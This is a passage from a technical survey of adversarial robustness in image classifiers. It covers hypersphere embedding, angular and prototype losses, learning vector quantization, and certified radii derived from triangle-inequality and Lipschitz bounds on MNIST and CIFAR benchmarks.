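If clean features reveal so little, one alternative is to measure how far an attack moves them. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) did this for 48 small, fully connected networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 were each trained on one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets. The researchers mapped each network's last hidden layer in three dimensions and measured how far attacked images moved on the map, relative to the typical distance between two clean images.

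The results for accuracy and feature stability initially seemed to conflict. When each network was tested against the attack it had trained on, the networks trained on what the paper calls the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But across all three attacks, their features moved the most of any adversarially trained group. At the largest attack budget, only 30% of attacked images had their clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours in these networks.

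Most of this disagreement arises because the attacks differ in strength. FGSM moves every pixel by ε. The paper's ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so usually only one pixel moves by the full amount. Its perturbations were about a quarter as long as FGSM's in ℓ2. The table shows the results at the largest budget, 32/255, with this weaker attack labelled "scaled gradient".

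| Training | Accuracy lost under scaled gradient (points) | Accuracy lost under FGSM (points) | Feature movement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| On scaled gradient | 17.3 | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 10.2 | 32.6 | 0.206 |

When each set of networks is tested on its own attack, the scaled-gradient networks appear more robust, losing 17.3 points while the FGSM networks lose 32.6. When both sets face the same attack, the FGSM networks do better on either one, and their features also move less. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of attack causes the reversal. Their result is more a reason to avoid comparing defences under different attacks than evidence that geometry and robustness conflict.

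Feature movement under attack is closer to the λ of the margin condition than any clean measurement is, but it depends on the attack, and these were single-step attacks on very small networks. It also doesn't show whether a feature has crossed a decision boundary. Under FGSM, training on the scaled-gradient attack reduced feature movement by 28% compared with ordinary training, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%.

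## Geometric losses combined with adversarial training

The geometric losses described so far are computed only on clean images, so they do not control how far an attack can move the features. When they are combined with adversarial training and computed on attacked images, a term that pulls features towards a class centre acts on φ(x + δ). It therefore directly penalises the displacement λ, which must be small for the margin argument to hold. But Su and colleagues found that adversarial training alone already clusters the attacked features of its training images, so a geometric loss may add little.

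### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, borrowed a technique from face recognition. (The lead author is the same Pang who devised the Max-Mahalanobis losses.) An ordinary logit w_l·z equals ‖w_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l, where θ_l is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class l. Hypersphere embedding changes it in four steps:

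1. Divide the features by their length, which puts them on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Divide each class's weight vector by its length and drop the biases. The logits are now simply the cosines cos θ_l.
3. Multiply the cosines by a scale s, which was 15 on CIFAR-10.
4. During training only, subtract a margin m from the correct class's cosine. On CIFAR-10, m was 0.2.

The training loss on an attacked image of class y is then

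−log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{l≠y} exp(s·cos θ_l) ) ]

The weight vectors serve as class centres on the sphere, and the network learns them.

Pang and colleagues give two reasons for normalising the features. First, it makes the attack used in training more efficient. Without biases, the length of the feature vector doesn't affect which class the network predicts, but it does affect the cross-entropy, so an attack that follows the gradient wastes part of each step on changing the length. On an ordinarily trained network, two PGD steps left 50.4% accuracy with the usual objective and 33.8% when the attack normalised the features. Second, normalisation lets hard images, which are mostly the attacked ones, dominate the weight updates. Without it, a network can keep lowering its loss on easy images by lengthening their features. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so well-learned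 images soon contribute little to the update.

The argument for normalising the weights is based on the fact that attacks make a network mistake dogs for cats far more often than for aeroplanes. When the network misclassifies an attacked image, the update moves the correct class's weight vector towards the wrong class's, in both length and direction, and the two vectors can oscillate. Normalising fixes their lengths, which removes part of this oscillation.

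Pang and colleagues justify the scale s by numerical stability. Even with ten ideally spaced classes and features exactly on the correct weight vector, the cosines are 1 and −1/9, so without a scale the softmax would give the correct class a probability of only 25%. With s = 15, the probability is more than 99.999%.

The margin pushes the correct class to score higher than the others by a set gap, as in a support vector machine. With a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2, if the correct class ties with a wrong one, the loss is computed as if the correct class were about twenty times less probable than the wrong one, since e^(15 × 0.2) ≈ 20.

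The margin is the only one of the four steps that explicitly enforces separation, and it contributed the least. Under 20-step PGD, plain adversarial training reached 54.0% accuracy. Normalising only the features gave 54.5%, normalising only the weights 53.9%, and normalising both 59.0%. Adding the margin raised this to 59.4%. With TRADES, a margin of 0.2 added 1.7 points, but a margin of 0.5 lowered robust accuracy by four points and clean accuracy by almost eight, compared with no margin.

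### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

The main results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with a WideResNet-34-10 (a 34-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of channels). FAB is a minimum-perturbation attack that is also part of AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.75 | 53.97 | 51.63 | 51.23 |
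| Adversarial + hypersphere | 86.19 | 59.36 | 57.59 | 54.45 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 56.48 | 54.84 | 53.58 |
| TRADES + hypersphere | 84.88 | 62.02 | 60.75 | 53.50 |

Gains of five or six points under PGD would be impressive for almost no extra computation. The technique also helped forms of adversarial training that need less computation. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 31.4% to 39.9%.

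However, most of the CIFAR-10 gain depends on the attack's objective. Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack that maximised the training loss, including its scale and margin. This lowered the hypersphere network's accuracy to 55.25% after 20 steps and 52.54% after 500, and its advantage over plain adversarial training shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9 at 500 steps.

The scale probably explains the difference. According to the paper's formulas, the standard attack maximises the cross-entropy of the unscaled cosines. No class can then be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as another, so the gradient pulls the input towards all nine wrong classes at once. Attacks on the prototype conformity and Max-Mahalanobis losses had the same weakness. Suppose the two nearest wrong classes have cosines of 0.5 and 0.2. Unscaled, the nearer class gets only 1.35 times the weight of the other. With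 s = 15, it gets 90 times the weight, so the attack mainly targets that class. The paper's analysis of the attack direction assumes that one wrong class dominates, which unscaled cosines cannot ensure. The attack used during training had the same unscaled objective, so the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

Query attacks support the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues ran SPSA on the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, which avoids the problem. After 80 iterations, hypersphere embedding was 0.3 points ahead with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, but 1.3 points behind with a third training method.

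Under AutoAttack, Pang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.16% for the WideResNet-34-10 and 53.74% for a WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide. They did not train matching networks without the embedding, but Croce and Hein had measured 53.42% for the wider architecture after adversarial training with early stopping, 0.3 points lower.

Two later papers include the missing comparison: *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) and *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

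| Source | Dataset and network | Training | Without hypersphere | With hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 51.80 | 51.65 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 53.06 | 52.11 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 23.89 | 23.55 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 24.65 | 24.10 |
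| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 48.20 | 47.29 |
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 24.98 | 25.73 |

The embedding lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, each time by less than a point. Both papers were promoting a rival method, and neither reports how much these baselines vary across repeated runs. Even so, a real gain of five points would very likely have shown up in at least one of the six comparisons.

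### Angular regularisers

Fakorede and colleagues argue that adversarial training with hypersphere embedding makes too little use of the angles. They keep the scaled cosine loss, set the margin to zero and add two terms:

α · (θ′_y)² + β · (1/K) · Σ_i max_{j≠i} cos(w_i, w_j)

Here θ′_y is the angle between the attacked image's features and the weight vector of the correct class. The α term makes attacked features compact. The β term pushes each class's weight vector away from its nearest neighbour, using the same formula that Mettes and colleagues used to place their prototypes.

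Fakorede and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without each term. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over four runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

| Loss | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled cosines only | 62.34 | 50.97 |
| + compactness of attacked features | 61.52 | 53.10 |
| + separation of classes | 63.37 | 51.15 |
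| + both | 63.28 | 52.69 |

Compactness raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points, while separation made almost no difference on its own and slightly lowered accuracy when combined with compactness. Under PGD, separation helped more than compactness, so it would have looked like the useful ingredient if PGD had been the only attack used.

The result fits the margin argument, since only the compactness term involves attacked features.

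The gain over ordinary adversarial training is still small. The full method reached 52.69%, which is 0.9 points above plain adversarial training and slightly below TRADES at 53.06%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 25.32%, compared with 24.65% for TRADES. Several baseline figures match those in the 2020 hypersphere paper to the decimal, so some may not come from new training runs.

### Prototypes that double as classifier weights

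In the centre loss, the class centres and the classifier's weight vectors are separate parameters that can differ. Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati (2025), in *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning*, use one vector per class as both the centre and the weight vector. They trained this version, called DPNP and published in January 2025, without adversarial examples, and measured clean accuracy and the angles between classes. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 95.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% for cross-entropy, and the smallest angle between two classes grew from 70° to 92°.

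Adv-DPNP, the later version by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, adds adversarial training. Each prototype c_j has length 40, which the training restores at the start of every epoch, and the logit of class j is c_j·z/40. The loss has three parts:

- For each clean image and its attacked copy, the cross-entropy plus a small multiple of ½‖z − c_y‖², which pulls the features towards their prototype.
- For each class, a repulsion between its prototype and the nearest rival prototype. It sums the square roots of the coordinate differences, with a minus sign, so the push is strongest when two prototypes are close.
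- For each pair of clean and attacked images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, as in TRADES.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues train the feature extractor on both clean and attacked images. They train the prototypes only on clean images, by blocking the gradient from attacked images to the prototypes. They want the prototypes to be stable anchors for the clean classes, so that training moves attacked features towards the prototypes and not the reverse. However, the algorithm as printed also updates the prototypes using the divergence term, which compares clean and attacked predictions, so attacked images may still have some indirect influence on the prototypes.

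All the networks in the next table are ResNet-18s, trained with ten PGD steps and tested at ε = 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the PGD attack used in testing takes 20 steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
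|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 76.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 83.78 | 52.75 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 29.17 | 24.98 |
| Adversarial + hypersphere | 80.28 | 50.77 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 29.35 | 25.73 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 53.18 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 30.17 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 51.94 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 29.46 | 25.61 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 53.68 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 30.80 | 25.39 |

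On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, both hypersphere embedding and MART did better than Adv-DPNP. Adv-DPNP improved clean accuracy more clearly, beating TRADES by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100 at about the same robustness. It also did best on images with everyday corruptions such as blur and noise, averaging 76.7% compared with 76.2% for plain adversarial training.

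Gradient masking does not seem to inflate these results. On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP's accuracy is 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, the same gap as for plain adversarial training, and 500 PGD steps lower accuracy little more than 40 do. The cause of the gain in clean accuracy is less clear. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues do not remove the parts of the loss one at a time. Half of each Adv-DPNP training batch is clean images, while plain adversarial training uses none, so the clean images may account for some of the gain.

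They do measure the resulting geometry, so it can be compared directly with robustness. The next table gives the smallest angle between two class centres on CIFAR-10, and the scatter of attacked features within classes relative to the scatter between classes (lower values mean more compact classes).

| Training | Smallest angle | Scatter ratio under PGD | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
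| MART | 58° | 0.189 | 48.18 |
| Adversarial | 65° | 0.161 | 48.20 |
| Adversarial + hypersphere | 73° | 0.271 | 47.29 |
| TRADES | 74° | 0.254 | 49.00 |
| Adv-DPNP | 95° | 0.084 | 49.18 |

Adv-DPNP comes close to the ideal angle of 96° between classes and has a third of TRADES's scatter, yet the two are almost equally robust. TRADES has looser clusters than plain adversarial training but is slightly more robust to AutoAttack. Among adversarially trained networks, then, large differences in compactness and separation accompany differences of only a percentage point or two in robust accuracy, and not always in the expected direction.

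The scatter ratio averages over all features and directions, which may be why it predicts robust accuracy so poorly. Robust accuracy depends on the images near a decision boundary, so tightening a cluster of images that were already robustly classified does not improve it.

### Older combinations under AutoAttack

Several of the networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 combined adversarial training with a loss on features. Their results on CIFAR-10 appear below, in per cent, at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES).

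| Training | Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss + adversarial | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Triplet loss + adversarial | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Feature scattering | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |

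The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss alone left 0.00% accuracy under attack, so practically all of the combined model's 43.48% comes from adversarial training. The combined model still showed some gradient masking, since APGD on the cross-entropy left 57.07% accuracy and the gradient-free Square Attack left only 49.73%. For Mądry and colleagues' network, Square Attack left the higher accuracy of the two.

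The combination scores 43.48%, roughly level with Mądry and colleagues' network, but it uses a ResNet-32, which is far smaller than their WideResNet-34-10. The loss might therefore have helped a weaker architecture catch up. Testing this would require an AutoAttack result for a ResNet-32 trained adversarially with plain cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein's evaluation does not include.

The triplet method comes from Mao, Zhong and colleagues' *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For an attacked image x′, a clean image p of the same class and a clean image n of another class, it adds the loss

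max( 0, D(x′, p) − D(x′, n) + α )

where D is one minus the cosine between two images' features. The attacked image has to be closer to its own class than to the other class by the margin α. As n, the method picks the closest image of another class in the batch, since most other choices already satisfy the margin and teach the network nothing.

This network lost only 2.6 points under AutoAttack and stayed 3.4 points above Mądry and colleagues' network with the same architecture. That is the largest remaining advantage of any geometric loss in this section. But plain adversarial training on that architecture has also improved, from 44.04% for the original network to 51.80% for Fakorede and colleagues' baseline, so better training settings can more than account for a difference of 3.4 points. Pang and colleagues note that sampling triplets takes a lot of computation and can introduce biases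 when some classes have more images than others.

Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang (2019), changes how training generates adversarial examples. It perturbs a whole batch together to maximise the optimal transport distance between the clean and attacked batches, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. This objective ignores the labels, so the network need not misclassify the resulting examples. Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than reported, and lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network.

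The only available result for the prototype conformity loss combined with adversarial training is the 46.7% robust accuracy that Mustafa and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. They measured it with the same ten-step PGD attack that had greatly overestimated the robustness of the loss alone, so it is at best a loose upper bound.

### What raised robust accuracy by 2026

The strongest CIFAR-10 networks are now far ahead of all these results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list with ordinary classifiers. The most robust is a WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so the robust model is still less accurate there, but its 5.9-point shortfall is smaller than most on the list, which average 12 points.

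More data and larger models account for much of this progress. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the leading recipe as adversarial training on large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, often with the TRADES loss. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use between 1 million and 50 million such images, while the original training set has 50,000. *Auto-ART* lists the 2023 network that established the recipe at 70.69% robust accuracy, about 18 points more than TRADES achieved in 2020. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

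Recent work still uses losses on the features, but not always with one target per class. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training brings clean and attacked features closer together but makes the features less diverse. They add a loss term that pulls each attacked image's features, after a learned projection, towards those that a frozen diffusion model computes for a slightly noisy copy of the same image. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The term gives each image its own target, unlike a prototype loss, which penalises differences between images of a class by giving them all the same target.

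## Prototype classifiers with proven robustness

Mustafa and colleagues' margin argument assumed a limit on how far an attack can move the features, but none of the losses in the previous sections provided a proven limit. If a classifier compares the image itself with its prototypes, the limit is the perturbation budget, because there is no feature map. If a network computes features first, a bound on how much it stretches distances can provide the limit. In both cases, one can calculate the image's certified radius, a distance within which no attack changes the prediction.

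A model's certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Learning vector quantization

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ) in the 1980s. An LVQ classifier stores one or more prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a point in input space, such as an image of a digit, and training moves these points. The classifier gives a new input the class of the nearest prototype.

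Kohonen's update rule was a heuristic. Sato and Yamada replaced it in the 1990s with a loss that gradient descent can minimise, and called the result generalised LVQ (GLVQ). Let d₊ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The loss for that input is

μ = (d₊² − d₋²) / (d₊² + d₋²)

It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right.

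The denominator keeps the prototypes from drifting apart indefinitely. Take two prototypes, each at distance t from the midpoint between them, and an image at distance ρ from that midpoint and distance m from the decision boundary. Then d₋² − d₊² = 4tm and d₊² + d₋² = 2(t² + ρ²), so

μ = −2tm / (t² + ρ²)

For a correctly classified image, this is lowest at t = ρ, when the prototypes are as far from the midpoint as the image is. A softmax cross-entropy on the same squared distances would depend only on 4tm, so it would keep falling as t grew, even if m, the distance an attacker has to cover, stayed the same.

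### A certified radius from the triangle inequality

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. By the triangle inequality,

- the nearest correct prototype is now at most d₊ + r away;
- every wrong prototype is still at least d₋ − r away.

The prediction cannot change while d₊ + r is less than d₋ − r, so every attack fails if it is smaller than

(d₋ − d₊) / 2

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this for every norm, and also for seminorms, which may assign length zero to some nonzero changes. The classifier and the attack budget must use the same norm or seminorm. The classifier has already computed both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took less than the 15 seconds that randomized smoothing needs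 for one image. Randomized smoothing is slower because it classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote.

A prototype classifier's robustness still depends on its training loss. Saralajew and colleagues compared GLVQ on MNIST with robust soft LVQ, which trains its prototypes with a softmax and cross-entropy. Both models used ℓ∞ distances and 128 prototypes per class. Robust soft LVQ had the higher clean accuracy, 98.3% against 96.3%, but at ε = 0.3 PGD fooled it on every image, while GLVQ had a certified accuracy of 79.4%. Robust soft LVQ has no training term that directly enlarges d₋ − d₊.

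### The exact distance to the boundary

For Euclidean distance, the radius between two prototypes has an exact formula. Let w₊ be the correct prototype and w₋ the wrong one. The difference ‖x − w₋‖² − ‖x − w₊‖² is linear in x, because the ‖x‖² terms cancel, and its gradient is 2(w₊ − w₋). The boundary, where the difference is zero, is therefore a hyperplane. Dividing the current value by the length of the gradient gives its distance from x:

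(d₋² − d₊²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖)

The exact distance equals the triangle bound multiplied by (d₊ + d₋)/‖w₊ − w₋‖, which is never below 1. The two agree only when x lies on the line between the prototypes. If d₊ = 6, d₋ = 7 and the prototypes are 5 apart, the triangle bound is 0.5 and the exact distance is 1.3. Real images usually lie well off that line. Handwriting varies in many ways unrelated to the difference between two digits, and this variation increases both d₊ and d₋.

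Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, extended the calculation to many prototypes per class. The attacker then has to bring the image closer to some wrong prototype than to every correct one. Finding the smallest such change is a quadratic program, which a standard solver handles in about half a second per image. Comparing each wrong prototype only with the nearest correct one gives a faster lower bound. They also used the fact that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some attacks. On an MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, the average ℓ2 radius was

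- 0.39 with the triangle bound;
- 1.86 with the distance to the hyperplane;
- 1.96 after adding the pixel range;
- 1.99 with the exact calculation.

Voráček and Hein trained their classifier by maximising the average of the fast bound over the training images. They capped each image's radius so that a few easy images could not gain large margins at the expense of the rest. The table compares their classifier with others on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The last column gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, found by an attack for the networks and by the exact calculation for the prototype and nearest-image classifiers. All figures are percentages.

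| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the bound | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Nearest training image | 96.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Network trained with a Lipschitz bound (GloRo) | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |

The GLVQ model came from Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, whose triangle bound had certified only 34.4% for it. That bound was too loose to detect nearly half of the model's robustness. The prototype classifier has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but the GloRo network may be more robust, since its true figure lies between 62.8% and 81.9% and may be above 73.0%.

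### Why the learned metric was the weakest

Before either proof, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, had attacked three versions of LVQ on MNIST. Besides plain GLVQ, they tested

- tangent LVQ, which replaces each prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface, so that one prototype can cover variations of a digit;
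- matrix LVQ, which learns a matrix Ω along with the prototypes and measures the distance ‖Ωx − Ωw‖.

They ran several attacks for each norm and counted an image as fooled if any of them succeeded within the budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the versions with several prototypes per class, an ordinary convolutional network, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

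| Model | Clean | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adversarially trained network | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1.5 |
| GLVQ | 95 | 68 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Tangent LVQ | 97 | 77 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Matrix LVQ | 93 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

GLVQ and tangent LVQ did best under ℓ2 attacks without any adversarial training. Their robust accuracies are upper bounds, from attacks at default settings, but a later exact calculation by Voráček and Hein supports the GLVQ figure, giving 69.7% at the same budget for a similar model. Many of the adversarial images also looked like blends of two digits, as expected if the attacker had to cover much of the distance between them.

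Matrix LVQ also maximises a margin, but it measures the margin after applying Ω, so a large margin can correspond to a small distance in the original image space. Suppose two prototypes differ by 4 in a direction along which images of the same class vary a lot, and by 0.4 in a direction along which they hardly vary. Plain Euclidean distance puts the boundary about 2 units from either prototype. A learned metric may do better on clean images by giving no weight to the first direction and relying on the second, but the boundary is then 0.2 units away. With one prototype per class, matrix LVQ was more accurate than GLVQ on clean images (88% against 83%), but its median distance to an adversarial example was 0.5, against 1.5 for GLVQ.

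Saralajew and colleagues add that matrix LVQ tends to collapse most input directions and stretch the few that remain. The largest stretch is the largest singular value of Ω, which is also the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to Ωx. Training constrained the squares of the 784 singular values to sum to 1. If all the values were equal, each would be 0.036. If only one were nonzero, it would be 1, or 28 times as large, and the same margin after applying Ω would guarantee an input radius only one twenty-eighth as large.

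The 2020 proof covers matrix LVQ, but only for perturbations measured by ‖Ωδ‖, whereas attack budgets limit changes to the pixels. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) notes that earlier metric-learning methods did not aim for robustness to small input changes. Its algorithm builds on a lower bound for the smallest perturbation that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier with a learned metric.

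### A certified radial basis classifier

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) derives a robustness certificate for classifiers that add up evidence from many prototypes, whereas nearest-prototype rules use only the closest prototype of each class. The prototypes, called components, are not assigned to classes. A component's response to an input at distance d is exp(−d/σ), and a class's probability is a weighted sum of the responses. The absence of a component can also count as evidence for a class.

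The proof again starts from the triangle inequality. If only presence counts and all components share the same σ, a perturbation of size r changes every response by a factor of at most e^(r/σ) in either direction. The correct class's probability p_y can fall by at most that factor, and a rival's probability p_j can rise by at most that factor. The prediction is therefore safe while

r < (σ/2) · ln(p_y / p_j)

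holds for every rival j. With one component per class, the logarithm is (d₋ − d₊)/σ for the nearest rival, and the formula becomes the GLVQ radius. Counting absence as evidence, or using squared distances, makes the formula longer and the bound looser.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1, averaged over five training runs. The models were small, with 20 components or, for GLVQ, two prototypes per class.

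| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| Components, ordinary margin loss | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Components, trained on the certificate | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Components with tangent distance | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |

Training on the certificate raised certified accuracy by 15 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 5, so it tightened the bound more than it improved the classifier. The version with tangent distance has the best accuracy under AutoAttack but no certified accuracy. Its robustness may well be real, since AutoAttack includes attacks that don't depend on the softmax, but nobody has proved it. Saralajew and colleagues write that they do not know why all of these shallow models, even those trained without a robustness loss, do so well under attack.

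These radial units compare prototypes with pixels, whereas the 2019 radial basis blocks that AutoAttack reduced to 0% accuracy were placed among the layers of a convolutional network. Saralajew and colleagues also put their classifier on top of a deep network, where it correctly identified 87.8% of the birds in a 200-species dataset. In that setup, the certificate applies only to changes in the features the network extracts.

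### From feature margin to input margin

A large certified radius in feature space does not guarantee robustness to small pixel changes. Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes on the features of a fixed network, AlexNet. Distances between these features, normalised in a standard way, match human judgements of image similarity better than pixel distances do. The classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.5% certified accuracy for perturbations measured in that feature distance. Under ℓ∞ attacks on the pixels, its accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

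The missing link is the Lipschitz constant L of the feature map φ. If the attacker moves the input by r, the features move by at most Lr. They stay within their certified radius, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

r < (d₋ − d₊) / (2L)

where d₊ and d₋ are now distances in feature space. The exact formula for two prototypes becomes (d₋² − d₊²)/(2L‖w₊ − w₋‖) in the same way. L does not have to hold everywhere, only between the image and the points within the radius being certified.

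The limit of about 4.3 calculated earlier for the Max-Mahalanobis centres is a case of this formula, with a feature margin of 7.45 and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. It applies to images whose features lie exactly on their centre. The requirement is stricter for images that training has not brought all the way there:

| Position of the features | Feature margin | L needed at ℓ∞ 8/255 | L needed at ℓ2 0.5 |
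|---|---|---|---|
| On the correct centre | 7.45 | 4.3 | 14.9 |
| 3 units towards a wrong centre | 4.45 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 6 units towards a wrong centre | 1.45 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

Limiting L also restricts which images the network can map exactly to their class centres. When L is 4.3, two images of different classes can both map to their centres only if they are at least 3.5 apart in pixel space.

Moving the centres further apart does not help if L grows in proportion, as in the scaling example for the prototype conformity loss. Likewise, lowering L does not help if the margin shrinks in proportion. For example, multiplying the features by 0.1 makes both L and the margin ten times smaller. In the extreme case, a network that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 and no margin.

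### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so certificates use upper bounds. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, and a ReLU's is 1. The product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of 6.2, and ten with a constant of 1.5 give 58. The bound is also loose, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most.

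Tighter methods consider several layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports lowering a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant of a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58, and reaching 9.8 on MNIST with 97.1% accuracy. Judging robustness from these constants also requires the margins of the same networks. As a rough guide, a constant of 13.58 with a feature margin of 7.45 would certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.55, just above the usual budget of 0.5 but less than a third of the 1.74 in the example above.

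Another approach builds each layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass.

One can also smooth an existing feature map by averaging its output over Gaussian noise added to the input. If the features have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged map has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/σ. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) uses this idea to certify nearest-prototype classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples. With features of length 1, the prototypes are at most 2 apart, so the feature margin is at most 1 and the certified ℓ2 radius is at most about 1.25σ. The method cannot compute the average exactly, so it estimates it from samples,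 and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

### Penalising the stretch during training

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, which Khalid, Gehring and Paaßen published in November 2026, combines GLVQ with a network trained to stretch distances less. The training does not bound L. It penalises stretching on random samples, in two stages:

1. For each training image x, draw a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise, and train the network and a linear classifier on the cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).
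2. Freeze the network and fit a GLVQ classifier to its features, with one prototype per class. The prototypes are images, which the network maps into feature space along with the inputs.

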